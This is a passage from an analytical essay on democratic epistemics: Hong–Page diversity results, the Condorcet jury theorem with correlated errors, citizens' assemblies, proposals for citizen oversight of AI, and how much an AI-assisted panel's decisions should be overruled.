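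Romaniega offers a rival theorem that does allow disagreement, in that one member can block another's suggestion. It compares an able group that has lost some of its diversity with a diverse group that has lost a little ability, and the able group does better. Romaniega admits that this result has no social content either, but it shows how easily a different choice of assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

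### Brennan's reply

Brennan and Landemore debated each other in *Debating Democracy* (2021). Brennan's main reply, already made in *Against Democracy*, is that real voters do not meet the theorem's conditions. Diversity helps people who have reasonably sophisticated models of the world, agree on the problem they are solving, and are willing to learn from one another. Many voters have very simple models or none, disagree about what the problem is, and rarely discuss politics with anyone who might change their minds. If Caplan is right that they also share systematic errors about economics, they lack the diversity the theorem requires as well.

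Ability also matters in Page's other well-known result, the *diversity prediction theorem*. It concerns a group that averages its members' guesses:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individual guesses − variance of the guesses

Suppose 40 nurses would resign if the departments closed, and three people guess 20, 50 and 80. Their average is 50, so the group's squared error is 100, which equals the average individual squared error of 700 minus the variance of 600. If a fourth person guesses 170, the variance rises to 3,150, but the average individual squared error rises to 4,750, so the group's squared error becomes 1,600. The group is now more diverse but less accurate. A new member helps only if she raises the variance more than she raises the average individual squared error, so diversity cannot simply replace ability.

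Brennan can therefore accept that diversity is valuable and still reject equal power for everyone. The state could give an exam and let the thousands who pass it deliberate together, which might combine a good deal of diversity and ability. Romaniega makes a similar point about "numbers trump ability", another result that Landemore derives. He thinks it would support a version of epistocracy if properly applied.

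Landemore answers this with the argument from uncertainty. Any exam selects for some ways of thinking, and its designers cannot know which ones future problems will require. The argument is strong against a permanent ruling class, which would face every problem that arose for decades. It is weaker in the hospital case, where the ministry already knows what the problem is and could invite a paramedic, a midwife and a rural bus operator.

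A lottery, too, can miss rare perspectives. If one adult in 50 has the relevant experience, an assembly of 101 has an 87% chance of including at least one such person. If only one in 200 has it, the chance falls to 40%. An assembly that wants to hear from people with a rare experience, such as giving birth in an ambulance, should probably call some of them as witnesses.

Landemore also says that, even if her argument fails to explain how existing democracies work, it can serve as a benchmark for improving them. She wants decision-making to become much more inclusive and equal. Most of Brennan's evidence concerns voters who have little reason to study the issues, unlike an assembly member who spends several weekends questioning doctors. But if today's electorates fall well short of the benchmark, their legitimacy and accuracy may still conflict, and Landemore has shown only how a better-designed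 democracy might reconcile them.

### Can AI systems supply the diversity?

Thompson complains that Hong and Page's "problem-solvers" are really algorithms, which can duplicate one another exactly. She jokes that ten copies of one would paint the same wall ten times. Her objection was a reason to doubt that the theorem applied to people, but it also suggests that the theorem fits AI systems much better. A ministry could ask one system to draft a hospital plan, pass the draft to another from a different developer, and continue until none of them could improve it. If the systems scored plans the same way but got stuck on different ones, they would come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

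If cognitive diversity is valuable because it produces better answers, and a set of AI systems can supply more of it at a higher level of ability, Landemore's argument would favour the AI systems over both the panel and the assembly. To avoid that conclusion, she needs to show either that the systems are too alike or that citizens can add something.

AI systems may be too alike. Developers train them on overlapping data, so different systems often make the same mistakes. Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (*Noema*, August 2026) cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. Many of the models held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Landemore suggests that several models in dialogue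 would be better than one, because their disagreements might leave a record that people could check, but she notes that a few companies would still control all of them. *The Economist*'s comparison covers only values, so it does not show how often the models would overlook the same flaw in a hospital plan.

Citizens may also know facts that nobody has recorded. A villager might know that the valley road floods most winters, or that farmers tend to put off calling an ambulance during the harvest. In the example of the four plans, she would be the driver who can improve plan B. But the panel can learn such things by asking, and AI is making it cheaper to ask. According to Landemore, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. Unrecorded knowledge is therefore a strong reason for the panel to consult villagers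 but only a weak reason to let them overrule it, though the second reason becomes stronger if officials consult villagers and ignore what they say.

It is harder to find out how people would respond to a plan. The nurses may not know whether they would move to the larger hospital until they have talked to one another and heard what the ministry is offering, so deliberation can produce information that did not exist when they were interviewed. An AI system might predict their choice from past closures, but the prediction could fail if this closure came with new terms.

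Citizens can also help decide what counts as a better plan. Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees on how to score plans, but the hospital dispute is largely about how to score a plan that saves lives but leaves villages an hour from help. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, recommends using assemblies for this kind of question. It says they should set values and acceptable levels of risk, fix limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review whether institutions behaved legitimately. It recommends leaving the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, who are faster and already have the knowledge.

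This is a sensible division of labour, but the Hong–Page theorem does not support it, because the theorem concerns the search for high scores, not who should set them. One could still argue from accuracy that a diverse group better understands what matters in people's lives. That may well be true, but it would need separate evidence. Otherwise the citizens' claim to set the scores rests on equality or non-domination, and no longer on Landemore's distinctive argument. As AI systems improve, her argument will probably be weakest on survival rates and travel times, where the systems can search widely and people can check the results.

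### How well real groups decide

Small groups can do much better than individuals when a correct argument is easy to recognise. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle. Students saw four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and had to choose which to turn over to test a rule about them. Only 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups. One member who saw the answer could usually show the others why it was right.

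Discussion can also help with estimates. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five agree on answers. The average answer of four groups was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual guesses. This is encouraging for assemblies, which also divide into small groups, but nobody in the crowd had anything to lose from an accurate answer.

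The benefits vary with the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research that found diversity matters more for estimating quantities, while ability matters more for hard technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may do worse on complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. That result concerns groups whose members do not work together, so it applies less to an assembly that deliberates. Still, the closure decision combines estimates, technical problems and value judgments, and no member can prove that she has found the right overall plan.

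Real citizens' assemblies are common enough to study. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. But most of the evidence concerns whether members learn, change their minds or agree with the wider public. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence about abortion, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing it for any reason. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system in 2004. The proposal won 57.7% in a referendum the next year, short of the required 60%, and 39% in a second referendum in 2009.

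The Irish result suggests that an assembly can anticipate what the public will accept. The Canadian result supports Lafont's worry that members who have deliberated may no longer think as the public does. Neither result shows whether the assembly was right, because people who disagree about abortion or electoral systems also disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

One experiment compares the public's work with that of experts more directly. Landemore describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. A model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles that Anthropic's staff had written. This is evidence that public input can improve a product by a standard that experts accept. But the participants contributed and voted on statements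 online and did not hear evidence, as members of an assembly would, and Anthropic, the model's developer, helped to run the comparison.

A fairer test for the hospital case would be to have the panel and the assembly forecast the same things, such as ambulance delays and resignations, and then to compare their forecasts with what happened. Even with a good result, the ministry would learn only which body to trust on the forecasts.

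### Proposals for citizens' power over AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for using lotteries to govern AI. In her August 2026 essay, Landemore says she would still prefer a worldwide, in-person process but doubts there is time for one. She proposes three stages.

AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. Within months, the companies would produce a draft global constitution for AI. People would then discuss the draft online, and AI systems would facilitate. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

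That last power, substitution, would let the global assembly replace an AI-assisted conclusion with its own text. But the assembly could not overrule a government or a company, because no court would enforce the constitution. Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though many signatories violate it. She hopes companies and states would comply to protect their reputations and to avoid being excluded from joint safety research or supplies of computer chips. The threat of exclusion works only if enough powerful participants are willing to exclude those that don't comply.

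The companies that build the chatbots could steer the early stages, because they would ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that the participants might not be representative. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without starting again. The comparison is fair only if the slower stages take place. If the companies stopped after the first stage, they could claim the world's approval for a document their own systems wrote.

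In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think that the AI race between companies, and between the United States and China, resembles a *stag hunt*. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, which each of them wants most. But if anyone leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry, so each hunter will cooperate only if she trusts the rest.

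Trust can fail even among fairly reliable partners. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. The company should slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that all the others will. If it has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five will is 59%.

Landemore and Tang's remedy is assurance, which needs verification and a witness that every side finds credible. They doubt that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, could reassure a rival government. They look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. If the race is a stag hunt, the assembly would not need to overrule anyone, because every participant already prefers a shared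 slowdown and lacks only confidence in the others. It might be enough for the assembly to report publicly and credibly on who was keeping to the agreed pace. But assurance will not stop a participant that would rather win the race than share a slowdown, and Landemore and Tang give the assembly no means of forcing it to stop.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would give citizens something closer to a legal power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three AI constitutions, the documents that set out the values a developer trains its models to follow. The candidates would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies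 that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

The council could therefore overrule federal officials who wanted to buy a model trained on other principles. It could not overrule the companies, which could give up the contracts or offer other models to other customers. Frazier expects few companies to refuse such lucrative work and thinks private buyers would come to prefer the same standard. The council would select constitutions without drafting them, although later councils could amend those already in place. This avoids asking 100 amateurs to write a technical document, but it limits them to the quality of the constitutions submitted. If the only serious submissions come from the companies, the council may approve documents the companies would have used anyway.

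The government would also have considerable influence over what the members learned. Under Frazier's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would help compile the briefing and assess the candidates, but would not choose among them. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that the government has since renamed its testing centre, which remains inside the Commerce Department. A council meant to check the government's choice of AI would therefore depend on a government department for much of its information. An independent secretariat that could commission its own experts would reduce this dependence.

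### Publics that outlast an assembly

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think the debate about AI and democracy pays too much attention to assemblies. They object that supporters of assemblies picture politics as reasonable individuals looking for the best answer, when much of it is competition for power among organised groups. People usually form their political views as members of churches, unions, parties and movements, which exist before and after any particular decision.

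*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* recalls a comparison, apparently first made by Mirabeau in 1789, between a representative body and a map drawn to scale. Farrell and Han object partly that an assembly maps the public at one moment and then disbands. Lasting groups can bargain repeatedly, and a group that loses today has a reason to accept the result if it can hope to win later. Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement this process but do not think it can replace it.

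One of their examples resembles the hospital case. When the United States revised the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys, doctors and scientists dominated the early discussion. Patients and donor families gradually gained a place in it, and the groups argued for about ten years. Most could accept the result, though not everyone was entirely happy with it. These people took part because they had a great deal at stake, not because they were chosen by lot, and they stayed long enough to understand both the algorithm and one another.

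A nurses' union and a villagers' campaign could play a similar part in the dispute over the emergency departments. They could spend years learning how the panel's model works. After the 101 assembly members had gone home, they would still be there to complain if the ministry closed the departments without providing the extra ambulances it had promised.

But some groups can organise more easily than others. Doctors have professional associations, while people who might need an emergency department next year cannot easily organise because they do not know who they are. Ten years is also a long time to wait if patients are dying in understaffed departments. A lottery gives unorganised people seats in proportion to their numbers, which the kidney process could not guarantee. The region could let the union and the campaign question the panel, give evidence to the assembly, and watch what the ministry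 does after the vote.

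## The Condorcet jury theorem and the value of independent errors

Landemore's case for deliberation depends on people thinking differently. Her case for majority rule depends on their making different mistakes, an idea that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. He argued in 1785 that a majority can be far more accurate than any of its voters. If he was right, 101 citizens could judge the hospital plan well even though none of them judges it nearly as well as a doctor. But the argument holds only if their errors are largely unrelated, and an AI system that everyone consulted could lead them to make the same ones.

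### How the theorem works

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann state the theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes that voters' errors are independent, so that once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as it grows.

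For an odd number of voters, n, the majority's accuracy is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k voters. The formula adds the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, either all three are right (0.55³) or exactly two are (3 × 0.55² × 0.45), so the probability that the majority is right is about 57.5%.

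Suppose one of the two hospital options, closing the departments or keeping them, really is better. The table gives the chance that a majority picks that option.

| Members | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The theorem works for the same reason that a coin biased towards heads will almost certainly land heads more often than tails if you toss it enough times. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, 101 tosses will produce about 56 heads on average, but the number typically varies by about 5, so tails will sometimes outnumber heads. In 1,001 tosses, the average is about 551 heads and the typical variation is only about 16. Tails can then outnumber heads only if the number of heads is about 50 below average, which almost never happens. The expected lead grows in proportion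 to the number of tosses, but the typical variation grows only with the square root of that number.

Adding two members to an assembly of 101 changes the result only if the first 101 split 51 to 50 and both newcomers vote with the losing side. The change can correct a wrong result or overturn a right one. When members are right 55% of the time, corrections are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, times as common as new errors, so each enlargement helps. When members are right only 45% of the time, new errors are more common by the same factor, and enlarging the group makes it less accurate.

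How large the group must be depends heavily on how competent its members are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each member is right 55% of the time, a group of 71 will have a correct majority more than 80% of the time. If each is right only 50.5% of the time, the group needs 7,083 members.

The members must also be answering the same question. If villagers vote on what would be best for their village and townspeople on what would be best for the region, their votes aren't estimates of the same thing, and we can't use the formula to judge whether the majority has found the better plan for everyone. Someone who thinks no plan is really better than another can't use the theorem either.

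### How many votes are there really?

A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it does not make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that voters are usually exposed to common causes, such as the same witnesses, language and concepts, or even the same noise and heat. A charming surgeon who gives the assembly a misleading account of survival rates will probably mislead many members at once.

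A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish measures how much this matters. If every pair of voters' errors has the same correlation, r, then n votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n independent votes has 1/n the variance of a single vote. Correlation between the votes makes this reduction smaller. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of the n correlated votes.

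Even a small correlation between members' errors can sharply reduce a majority's accuracy. Suppose 101 members are each right 55% of the time and the correlation r is 0.1, so that learning of one member's mistake raises the chance that another is mistaken from 45% to 50.5%. Their votes are then equivalent to 101/11, or about 9, independent votes, and the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to roughly 62%. Recruiting more members hardly helps, because the effective number of independent votes is only 9.9 with 1,001 members and can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case.

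If the correlation is 1, the assembly has a single effective vote. Members who all follow one adviser are exactly as accurate as that adviser, however many there are. For correlations between 0 and 1, the formula is only a rough guide to majority accuracy, because the same average correlation can arise from a few blocs of like-minded members or from a weak influence on everyone.

### Why common evidence limits accuracy

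Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem's conclusion that enormous groups are almost certain to be right is untenable. Suppose the evidence an assembly hears points the right way four times out of five. Each member is right 65% of the time when it does and 35% of the time when it misleads, which averages to 59%. Someone who knew only that average and assumed that members' errors were independent would badly overestimate how often a large assembly's majority is right.

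| Members | Accuracy if errors were independent | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 73% | 71% |
| 101 | 97% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The assembly cannot be right more than 80% of the time, because a large majority almost always votes for the option its evidence supports. Adding members reduces the risk that the group misreads its evidence, but not the risk that the evidence is misleading. The ministry would therefore gain more from finding a second, independent source of evidence than from adding 900 members.

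This example also explains what Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. Each assumption may be reasonable under some description of the case, but both are rarely reasonable under the same description. Independence is plausible if we hold the common causes fixed and consider only cases in which the assembly hears these witnesses and reads this briefing. Members' remaining errors may well be unrelated in such cases. But if the briefing is misleading, most members will probably be wrong, so we can no longer safely assume that each is right more than half the time. Competence is plausible again if we consider hospital decisions in general, because briefings are usually sound. But then errors are no longer independent, because a bad briefing misleads everyone together.

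Their own version of the theorem offers a more modest but much more believable defence of large groups. It replaces competence in every case with a tendency to competence. Members may be worse than chance in some cases, but they must be better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they are worse by that margin. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

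The limit would be higher if members brought their own evidence. Suppose each member remembers how long an ambulance took to reach a relative. A hundred such memories contain more information than a hundred readings of one briefing. The memories can still share a flaw, for example if most of the journeys took place during the same strike. Even so, the extra information is a reason to ask members what they have seen before showing them the panel's report.

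### Independence and competence

Neither independence nor competence implies the other. If all 101 members secretly tossed coins, their errors would be independent, and the assembly would be right half the time. If they all voted as the region's best doctor advised, each might be right 90% of the time, but the assembly would be right no more often than any one member. Someone who praises an assembly because nobody influenced its members still has to show that they judge better than chance.

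Voters may not be more likely to be right than wrong, which is partly why Estlund rejects the theorem as a basis for democracy. Under the theorem, the majority in a large group is nearly always right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, but nearly always wrong if each is more likely to be wrong.

It is also hard to check which kind of group one has. In *Does this democracy work?*, Williams (2025) compares the problem with testing the first thermometers. Chemists needed to know the water's temperature to check a thermometer's accuracy, but they needed an accurate thermometer to measure that temperature. Similarly, the best way to learn whether citizens judge justice better than chance would be to compare their votes with the right answers, but people dispute what those answers are. Williams thinks this is a problem for epistocrats as well as democrats. It is less serious for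 ambulance times, which anyone can measure, than for the decision to close.

When members of an assembly deliberate, they usually come to rely on the same sources, so their errors become more correlated. But they also learn, and Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that deliberation usually makes them more competent, although it can also spread misleading evidence or lead a group to follow a bad leader. If discussion raised the correlation between members' errors from 0 to 0.1, each member's accuracy would have to rise from 55% to about 65% for the assembly to remain roughly as accurate as before. That is a large improvement, but several weekends of hearing evidence might produce it if members started out knowing very little.

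Unequal competence causes another difficulty. If a doctor who is right 90% of the time takes a vote with two neighbours who are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so she would do better alone. Choosing members by lottery avoids one form of this problem. If a ministry fills seats in order of ability, each additional member is less competent than the last, whereas a larger random sample is on average as competent as a smaller one. A small group of experts can still do better than a larger random sample. If errors are independent, the majority of nine doctors who are each right 70% of the time is right 90% of the time, and it would take roughly 165 citizens who are each right 55% of the time to match them.

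Those nine doctors lose this advantage if they all accept the recommendation of one AI system. Their majority is then exactly as accurate as the system, and their nine votes provide no more evidence about the plan than the system's recommendation alone.

### When members copy an adviser

Most people who consult an adviser follow the advice only some of the time. In a classic jury theorem model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgment. Suppose the leader is an AI system that is right 80% of the time, and each of the 101 assembly members is right 55% of the time when using her own judgment.

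| Chance that a member copies the AI | Each member's accuracy | Assembly's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 84% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 87% |
| 20% | 60% | 82% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

A little copying helps: at 10%, the AI's advice makes members somewhat more accurate, and they still outvote it nearly half the time when it is wrong. With more copying, individual members keep improving but the assembly becomes less accurate. At 30%, each member judges noticeably better than an unassisted one, but the assembly is no more accurate than the AI alone. A member who compared her own record before and after she began using the AI would see only the improvement.

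The damage occurs when the AI is wrong. If members copy it 30% of the time, each is then right with probability only 0.7 × 0.55, or 38.5%, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong too. Once the chance of copying exceeds one in eleven, a majority of members this competent tends to repeat the AI's errors. This also makes the assembly much easier to steer, because a developer who wanted to control its vote would usually need only a moderate influence on each member.

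However, the model does not show that an assembly should always avoid AI. If the system were right 95% of the time, an assembly that copied it 30% of the time would also be right about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for one that never consulted it. In that case, someone who cared only about the assembly's own accuracy should let its members use the system.

The better argument for an unassisted assembly is that it errs at different times from the panel. To serve as a check, the assembly must make errors that are independent of the panel's. The jury theorem requires a different kind of independence, between the errors of individual members. Suppose the panel always accepts the AI's recommendation. If the unassisted assembly's errors are unrelated to the AI's, it is still right 84% of the time when the AI is wrong. An assembly whose members copy the same AI 30% of the time is right in fewer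 than 1% of those cases. The unassisted assembly will also reject some good plans, however, so these figures do not settle whether it is worth obeying.

### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

Members might consult AI systems from different companies to keep the benefits of AI without relying on a single adviser. This would work well if the systems made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. In another set, where most questions had more possible answers, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random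 guessing.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for how likely each model was to give each answer. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by asking another model.

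In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had been independent and individually just as accurate, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, but such unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare if the models had been independent.

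The most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's study came from different companies, so consulting several brands would not have helped much. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help either, and made their errors slightly more similar. Some of these shared errors may have been shared insights, since the majority view of 100 people is not always correct, but the nine models were also worth about two votes on a different task that had fixed answers. Kohli estimates that small groups of people would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the main tasks. That comparison is less secure because it comes from simulated groups of ten, not from the records of actual individuals.

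*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results from a legal test. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but a vote could not identify which one. A ministry would not know in advance which model was best either, so comparing the vote with the best model somewhat exaggerates the case against voting.

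Adding more models cannot solve the problem while their errors remain correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit on the independent evidence that a panel of AI judges can supply, however large the panel. At the correlation Kohli measured, the limit is about 2.6 independent votes.

Voting among AI systems can still help if they work from different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identified members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. All three used the same underlying model but received different inputs, and between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were made by neither of the others. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them. An assembly that wanted a second opinion from AI might therefore gain more by giving the same system different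 evidence than by having another system review the panel's evidence.

All these tests used questions with short, checkable answers, and none required models to weigh survival against distance. Developers have also released more capable models since Kim and Kohli ran their tests. The exact correlations may therefore not carry over to a hospital plan, but anyone who claims that several AI systems have independently confirmed the panel's view should have to show that the systems' errors are independent.

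### Do people stay independent of AI?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three AI models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one. But the correlation may partly reflect how Spiro measures error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Under this definition, two cautious forecasters will seem to err together whenever an event surprises them. If half the events happened, even two people who independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have errors that correlated at about 0.99.

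Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. He chose 179 questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events, that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The volunteers' combined forecasts moved toward what the models would have predicted, but also toward what eventually happened. After allowing for the movement toward the actual outcomes, Spiro found no clear influence from AI.

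This is only weak evidence that people remain independent. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer. An assembly member who knows nothing about emergency medicine might be much more willing to defer to one.

AI can also influence an assembly that does not use it. A campaign group might use a chatbot to write a different letter to each member, with the same mistake in every letter. Witnesses might rely on a chatbot to prepare their evidence. Even with AI still banned from the meeting room, the members' errors would no longer be independent.

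Persuasion can make members' votes both more correlated and more accurate, as when an AI system points out a real flaw in the panel's staffing figures. The danger comes from arguments that persuade people equally well whether or not the arguments are true. Williams describes "Trojan horses", self-interested proposals that their supporters present as serving the public, and notes that they need only push slightly competent voters slightly below chance. A group's size offers no protection against a deception that reaches everyone. If such a campaign lowered each member's accuracy from 55% to 49%, the accuracy of an assembly of 101 would fall from 84% to 42%, and that of an electorate of 1,001 from 99.9% to 26%.

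### Protecting the assembly's independence

Some uses of AI threaten members' judgment more than others. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, distinguish tools that replace people's reasoning from tools that support it. A system that weighs competing arguments for members, or drafts their contributions, replaces their reasoning. A system that translates a witness's testimony, or asks members to set out their values before a discussion, supports it. The paper is mainly about preserving citizens' ability to deliberate, but the distinction also matters for independence. If 101 members all receive the same AI summary of the evidence, its omissions affect all of them. Translation can introduce shared errors too, though an interpreter can check a translation more easily than anyone can check a judgment about which arguments matter.

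The assembly's evidence probably matters more than its software. If members hear only from the panel and read only a report based on the panel's model, they can repeat the model's errors even if they never use it themselves. They need some witnesses who have not relied on that model, and preferably an analyst who starts from the ambulance service's original records. Members could also write down their views before the first discussion, so that the organisers could later see how far one speaker or document had moved everyone in the same direction.

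Even these precautions would not guarantee independence from AI, because the models learned from human writing. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to make similar errors to the models on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five broad subjects and disappeared in a smaller set of later questions, so it may be a coincidence. But if models have inherited common human prejudices, an unassisted assembly will share some of their mistakes. For example, both might overestimate the danger of long ambulance journeys because newspapers report the deaths that occur on them.

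If the ministry compared the accuracy of the panel and the assembly by having them forecast the same things, it could also see how often both were wrong. Suppose the panel gets 20 of 100 forecasts wrong and the assembly gets 30 wrong. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 6, so the assembly should be right on about 14 of the 20 forecasts the panel gets wrong. If both are wrong on 18, the assembly is right on only 2 of those 20, which makes it a poor check on the panel even though its overall accuracy is the same.

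## When a less accurate body improves decisions by overruling

An assembly that errs independently of the panel will catch some of the panel's mistakes but also reject some sound recommendations, and a rule for overruling has to account for both. Suppose each question has two possible answers, which are equally likely to be correct before anyone studies them. The AI-assisted panel is right 95% of the time. The assembly has 101 members, who are each right 55% of the time and err independently of one another and of the panel, so by the jury theorem their majority is right 84% of the time.

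### Overruling at every disagreement

On these assumptions, 10,000 questions would divide as follows:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly right | 8,015 | 422 |
| Assembly wrong | 1,485 | 78 |

If the assembly overrules the panel whenever they disagree, the assembly's answer always becomes the decision. Decisions are therefore correct 84% of the time, the same as the assembly alone, and the region would have done better to follow the panel every time. This is true whether or not the two bodies' errors are independent.

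Independence does determine how the disagreements divide. The two bodies disagree 1,907 times, and the assembly is right in only 422 of those cases, or 22%. If q is the share of overrulings that are right, then:

change in accuracy = share of decisions overruled × (2q − 1)

Here accuracy changes by 19.1% × (0.44 − 1), a loss of nearly 11 percentage points. Overruling raises accuracy only if q is above one half. A less accurate body can meet that condition by overruling only in disagreements where it is probably right. Without such selection, overruling improves decisions only if the panel is less accurate than it seems or some errors matter more than others.

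### How many votes outweigh the panel?

The size of the vote helps to identify those disagreements, because a majority of 70 out of 101 members is much less likely to be wrong than a majority of 51. Before anyone votes, the odds that keeping the departments open is the better option are 1 to 1. A member is about 1.22 times (55/45) as likely to vote to keep them open when that is the better option as when it isn't, so each vote to keep them open multiplies the odds by about 1.22. Each vote to close them divides the odds by the same number, and the panel's recommendation to close divides them by 19 (95/5).

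Opposing votes cancel, so only the assembly's margin counts. A margin of 13 votes multiplies the odds by 13.6, which is too little to offset the panel, but a margin of 15 multiplies them by 20.3, which is just enough. With 101 members, a margin of 15 means a vote of 58 to 43.

It is easier to add than to multiply, so theorists usually take logarithms and give each judge a weight:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

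Here p is the judge's chance of being right. With natural logarithms, the panel's weight is 2.94 and each citizen's is 0.20, so the panel counts for as much as 14.7 citizens. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that no way of combining independent votes is right more often than this weighting.

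Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better two alone. The group reaches 92.7% if votes are weighted so that the better two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. So much less accurate judges can still improve a decision, provided they decide only when the better judges disagree.

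The panel gives a single recommendation, so the assembly has no such tie to break, but a large margin serves a similar purpose. The table shows results for 10,000 questions under different voting rules.

| Votes needed to overrule | Panel errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 422 | 1,485 | 84.4% |
| 54 | 330 | 513 | 93.2% |
| 58 | 175 | 77 | 96.0% |
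| 68 | 4 | 0 | 95.0% |

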